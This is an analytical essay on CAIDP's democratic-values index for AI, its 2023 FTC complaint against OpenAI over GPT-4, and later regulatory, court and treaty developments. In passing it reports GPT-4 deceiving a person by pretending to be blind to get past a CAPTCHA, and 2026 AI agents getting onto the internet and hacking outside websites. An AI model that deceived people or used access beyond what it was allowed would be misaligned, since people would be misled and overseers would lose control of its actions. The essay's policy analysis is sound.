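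The written reports contain much more about practice than the scores do. In summer 2020, for example, the British government used an algorithm to help set school exam grades after the pandemic stopped the exams. The algorithm penalised strong pupils at schools with weak past results, and the government withdrew it after protests. CAIDP placed the United Kingdom in Tier II. Its researchers covered the algorithm at some length, but none of the twelve questions covered whether a government's own systems had harmed people.

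Canada's place in the 2026 top tier raises a similar problem. Rotenberg listed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among its strengths, although the bill had failed in Parliament. He also credited Canada with an active privacy commissioner and rules on automated decisions in government, which are much better evidence for a high grade.

The World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022) is more favorable. The forum's director, Pam Dixon, who had contributed to the index, praised the project for comparing strategies "on the books" with what happens "on the ground". That description fits the country reports better than the rankings.

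Readers can now compare CAIDP's index with others. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) covers 40 countries and combines policy documents with evidence on governance practices, research output and exposure to risk. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists an index of countries' progress in implementing the OECD's recommendation on AI. In 2020 CAIDP found the OECD's tracking mostly anecdotal, so this index could give CAIDP's researchers firmer evidence for question 2.

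### Can more than a thousand trainees grade consistently?

Rotenberg said in 2026 that the index relies on "objective, verifiable actions" by governments. Signing a treaty is one, and two researchers should rarely disagree about whether a country has done it. But they could easily disagree about whether public participation was "meaningful", or whether an oversight body was independent enough for a yes.

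Signs of this appeared even when the team was small enough to discuss every draft together. The 2020 report on the United Kingdom described the country's AI strategy as open and said the government encouraged public participation, but the country got a no on participation. The researchers may have had a good reason, but they didn't give it in their evaluation. One such answer could change a country's tier, because half a point was enough to separate Tier III from Tier IV.

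To make grading more uniform, CAIDP standardised the headings of its country reports, reviewed old scores in later editions, tied the human rights answer to an outside rating and kept its simple scale. The online version of the 2023 index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, also lets readers compare countries question by question. These steps help most with the questions that were already fairly factual.

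A better test would be to have two groups grade the same countries separately and compare their answers. The methodology chapter of the first edition doesn't describe such a test. CAIDP has more than a thousand contributors, so it could run one on a sample of countries without much extra work and publish how often the groups agreed.

It is also unclear how CAIDP now uses scores to place countries in the top tier. Rotenberg said countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I. Under the 2020 system, which weighted all questions equally, a "no" on participation would lower a country's score by only one point out of twelve, so the total could still be high. Either CAIDP has added a separate condition for the top tier or Rotenberg was speaking loosely.

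### Grading countries on causes CAIDP supports

CAIDP calls itself independent, but the country assessments in its index overlap with its campaigning. A government can now raise its grade by endorsing the Council of Europe treaty, which CAIDP campaigns for, and CAIDP can then use the grades to press other governments to sign.

The overlap was greater in 2020, when two of the twelve questions concerned the Universal Guidelines and the Social Contract. Rotenberg and Kisselburgh had helped write the Guidelines, and the Social Contract came from an affiliate of CAIDP's host institute. Governments had no formal way to endorse either document, so the researchers gave half a point for policies with similar aims, such as limits on facial recognition.

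Removing those two questions would have left Germany in first place. But France and Spain would have dropped from 9.0 to 8.0, below Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which would have stayed at 8.5. CAIDP's choice of frameworks therefore had a modest effect on the ranking. The replacements are easier to defend because governments negotiated and adopted them.

CAIDP answered in 2020 that every survey has some bias in its focus and questions, and that it had made its commitment to democratic values clear. It also based most of the questions on widely accepted international standards. That is a fair defence of an index that measures how closely governments follow a particular human rights agenda. It is weaker if someone uses the ranking as a neutral measure of how well countries govern AI, because a democracy might decline to sign the treaty and still protect people well through its own laws.

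The index has outside users. The Utah legislature's website has a copy of the 2022 edition's executive summary, and *ai amplified democratic backsliding*, which proposes a new index, cites CAIDP's as an existing example. Spanz (2025), in *The bible of AI and democracy is here*, was enthusiastic but mostly repeated CAIDP's own summary.

Many of the most prominent endorsements of the index come from people with ties to CAIDP, so their praise isn't independent evidence of its value, though they may be right. Alain Berset, head of the Council of Europe, called the index "a trusted global reference", and CAIDP gave him an award at the 2026 launch. Gabriela Ramos praised it while at UNESCO, which she called a CAIDP partner, and later helped close that event. Wonki Min, who commended its progress, had been on the first research team.

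Reviewers of the 2022 edition were more critical. They asked for a more detailed approach to human rights and for more on the use of AI in immigration and criminal justice, and CAIDP promised to cover these in the next edition.

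## What has CAIDP asked regulators and lawmakers to do, and what came of it?

CAIDP's most ambitious request was for the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT, the language models behind ChatGPT. It filed the complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI*, on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. Rotenberg signed as general counsel and Hickok as research director, along with Nidhi Sinha, Grace Thomson, Isabela Parisio and Christabel Randolph. Kisselburgh did not sign, so the complaint is evidence of CAIDP's position but not of hers.

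### The evidence against GPT-4

CAIDP alleged that GPT-4 was biased and deceptive and endangered privacy, children and public safety. Much of its evidence came from the system card OpenAI had published with the model, which described risks found in testing. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, help draft phishing emails and, when combined with outside data, help identify private individuals. It also described its safeguards as limited and "brittle". Forecasters recruited by OpenAI had predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the risk of a race between AI companies.

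CAIDP concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks". The system card is good evidence of that knowledge but much weaker evidence of harm, because showing that a model can draft a phishing email doesn't show that anyone has been defrauded. Some of the other evidence concerned different systems. The worst child safety examples came from Snapchat's My AI chatbot, and a study of extremist text had tested GPT-3.

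The clearest injury was a privacy failure that same month, when ChatGPT showed some users' chat histories to other people.

Using the system card this way could also discourage companies from disclosing risks. If a company's published list of risks becomes the main evidence against it, its lawyers will probably advise it to publish a shorter list next time. Yet CAIDP complained in the same document that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training data and size secret.

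### Was GPT-4 unfair or deceptive in law?

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency's main consumer protection power, bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
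3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

CAIDP argued that the FTC should treat GPT-4's false statements, or hallucinations, as deception. That is a stretch, because deception cases are usually about what a company tells people about its product, and OpenAI had publicly warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. CAIDP also cited an incident in which GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by tricking a person into thinking it was blind. In that incident, though, OpenAI hadn't misled a customer about what it was selling.

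The complaint makes a better deception argument only briefly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had suggested that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on questions already in its training data, which would inflate its exam scores. Those scores were OpenAI's own claims about its product, so the FTC could have asked for the evidence behind them.

The unfairness argument works best for the chat history leak, which users could not have prevented. CAIDP also had a good answer to OpenAI's policy requiring disclaimers from businesses that used its models for medical, legal or financial services. The FTC had told companies ten days earlier that merely warning customers about misuse was not enough. But CAIDP didn't weigh GPT-4's benefits to its users, which the FTC would have had to do before finding the release as a whole unfair.

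### Can voluntary principles count as "established public policies"?

CAIDP's boldest legal claim was that the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines are "established public policies" under the FTC Act. It wrote that the FTC "is expected to consider" such policies when deciding whether a practice is unfair. But under the statute, which CAIDP quotes in a footnote, the FTC "may" consider them alongside other evidence and can't use them as a primary basis for its decision.

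The argument is plausible for the OECD principles, which aren't binding but had been endorsed by the US government. It is very weak for the Universal Guidelines, which no legislature had adopted and which Rotenberg, who signed the complaint, had helped write. CAIDP cited the Guidelines' many endorsements, but these show only that specialists supported them. The FTC had said in its 1980 statement on unfairness that it would look for public policy in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions.

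Even if the FTC had accepted both texts as support, CAIDP would still have had to make its case with evidence of injury. EPIC nevertheless used similar language in October 2024, when it asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI for failing to meet "established public policy standards" (EPIC, 2024).

### The six remedies

CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, find that the release of GPT-4 broke the law, and then take six steps:

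1. Halt further commercial deployment of GPT.
2. Require an independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment.
3. Require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's guidance on AI before further deployment.
4. Require independent assessment throughout the life of the system.
5. Set up a public way to report incidents involving GPT-4, like the one the FTC has for consumer fraud.
6. Begin making rules with baseline standards for the generative AI industry.

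The requested halt got most of the attention. CAIDP linked it to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had published the day before. The letter, which Rotenberg had signed, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. CAIDP described this as "precisely the focus" of its complaint, but its remedy would have let OpenAI keep training a more powerful model as long as it didn't sell it. OpenAI's competitors could have both trained and sold such models.

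The FTC had imposed severe remedies on AI products before. CAIDP's web page on the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), cites two settlements, one with a photo app and one over children's data, that required companies to delete algorithms as well as data. But the FTC tied those remedies to particular data the companies had allegedly misused. CAIDP wanted the FTC to halt a general-purpose product because of a wide range of possible harms, which is much harder to justify.

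Incident reporting was probably the most practical of the six. The FTC could have started collecting reports without first proving that OpenAI had broken the law, and the reports might have supplied the evidence of injury that the complaint lacked.

### Did the complaint lead to the FTC investigation?

At first the FTC didn't respond. Randolph told the commissioners at an open meeting on 18 May 2023 that CAIDP hadn't even received an acknowledgement. On 10 July, CAIDP filed a supplement about investigations and legal proceedings against OpenAI in nine countries, including Italy, Canada and Japan.

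Three days later, The Washington Post published a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Mintz, counts 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled data unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had put consumers at risk of harm, including to their reputations.

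CAIDP described this as the investigation it had requested and said the demand "closely traces" its concerns. The FTC's questions did overlap with those concerns on the March data leak, safety checks before release and the handling of personal information. But the FTC also asked at length about false or disparaging statements about real people, which CAIDP had hardly discussed in March.

*FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (Logan, 2023) says the investigation came "on the heels" of CAIDP's supplement. The supplement probably didn't cause it, because the FTC would have needed more than three days to prepare a 20-page demand. The March complaint could have contributed. But the leak and the system card were already public, and FTC chair Lina Khan had argued in The New York Times in May for regulating AI, so the FTC might well have investigated anyway.

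Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the investigation in a letter to Khan that September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He didn't mention CAIDP. He wrote that the law required more than "fearmongering and fanciful speculation" for an investigation, and that the FTC had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use, not on its design. He compared the investigation to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also argued that looking for bias or misinformation in training data would amount to policing protected speech.

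The speech objection is serious, especially when applied to CAIDP's claims about disinformation. The speculation objection doesn't apply to the whole investigation, since the data leak had already happened. The FTC also needs less evidence to demand documents than to punish a company. By Cruz's own account, a demand requires reason to believe that the company has evidence of an unlawful practice. His speculation objection is therefore stronger against the halt CAIDP wanted than against the investigation.

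### Where the matter stands in late 2026

In November 2023, CAIDP filed a second, 37-page supplement urging the FTC to move forward. FTC investigations are normally confidential, as Mintz pointed out, and the outcome of this one is unclear. OpenAI later released many more models, so CAIDP did not get the halt it had asked for.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children. The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement case.

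The FTC opened a new investigation in the summer of 2026, covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The companies had disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had got onto the internet and hacked outside websites (Associated Press, 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

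The new investigation makes one part of CAIDP's 2023 complaint look stronger. The complaint quoted OpenAI's warning that more powerful models might pursue goals nobody had specified. A regulator could reasonably have called that speculative in 2023, but by 2026 there were incidents to investigate. The investigation doesn't show that CAIDP's legal theory was right, and nothing suggests that the complaint prompted it.

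State governments have come closer to CAIDP's original request. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That request goes further than CAIDP's because it covers development as well as sale. A group of other state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had misled users about ChatGPT's safety. Lau and colleagues also report that OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models in September.

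### Testimony, Zoom and state AI laws

CAIDP's other American campaigns asked for less drastic measures. Three weeks before the OpenAI complaint, Hickok told a House committee that the United States lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage AI. On 31 August 2023, CAIDP filed a complaint with the FTC about Zoom's use of AI. The video-call company had just faced a backlash over terms of service that seemed to let it train AI on customers' calls.

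State law became more important as Congress failed to pass a general AI law. CAIDP launched a California branch in 2024 to work with the state's legislators and agencies. In May 2025, it wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose a federal override of state AI laws. House Republicans had just proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium, which suggests that opposition extended far beyond CAIDP and its allies.

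The dispute then moved to the FTC, which CAIDP had asked to restrain OpenAI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). The agency has published a proposal and may end up restricting such laws.

CAIDP's most recent court campaign concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public, and that the law violates its constitutional rights, including free speech.

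The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In July, CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and several AI researchers filed a brief supporting the law. They argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) lists what secret training data can hide, including personal information, illegal material and test questions that make a model look more capable than it is.

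CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* points out that developers don't have to publish source code or model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that the law makes developers disclose everything. But a summary vague enough to protect trade secrets may also be too vague to show whether particular test questions were in the training data. The usefulness of the law and the strength of xAI's objection both depend on how much detail California requires.

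### The case against slowing AI or regulating it state by state

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports safer AI but opposes slowing development to achieve it, as the title of *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) indicates. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he contrasts politicians who want to constrain the pace of AI with "pragmatic" ones who want faster adoption and American leadership. On this view, a halt also harms people by making them wait for useful products.

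This is a reasonable objection to the first remedy in CAIDP's complaint, especially since CAIDP never estimated what a halt would cost. It applies much less to incident reporting or a summary of training data, because a company can provide both while still releasing products.

The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that uniform federal policies may protect consumers and competition better than a patchwork of state laws, and that excessive regulation at either level can impede innovation. A small company would find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty, but the argument for uniformity is strongest when there is a federal law to replace the state ones. If Congress overrode state laws without passing its own, the rules would be uniform mainly because few would remain.

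### The EU AI Act

In February 2023, CAIDP urged EU leaders to make completing the AI Act a priority and joined a coalition that wanted the Act to protect migrants better, according to headlines in *CAIDP Updates* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to risk. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit generally count as high-risk. Their developers have to manage risks, check data quality and make human oversight possible. People can ask for an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The rejected job applicant would therefore have a legal claim to some of what the Universal Guidelines promised her, and regulators could fine companies that broke the rules.

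The Act's ban on social scoring is stricter than the one in the Guidelines because it covers companies as well as governments. The coalition on migrants' rights had less success. The Act treats many uses of AI in migration and asylum as high-risk but permits them, and authorities register those systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, and California now has a similar requirement. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's requirement in August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect that same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

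### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. CAIDP sent recommendations to the Council's AI committee in 2021, and Hickok addressed the successor committee in January 2023. That month, civil society groups protested at being shut out of drafting the Council's AI treaty, and CAIDP blamed the United States for their exclusion. In November, CAIDP asked the US Senate to support the treaty.

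The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must assess the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain when AI significantly affects their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. These duties are close to CAIDP's aims, but the treaty has large exceptions. It does not cover national security. It covers public authorities directly but lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, so a government could join and still leave a company like OpenAI under fairly light rules.

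CAIDP counted 41 countries as having endorsed the treaty in 2024. That count probably includes all 27 EU members, because the EU signed on their behalf. Uruguay joined in September 2025. The treaty binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States signed under President Biden, but its signature alone doesn't oblige it to carry out the treaty's requirements.
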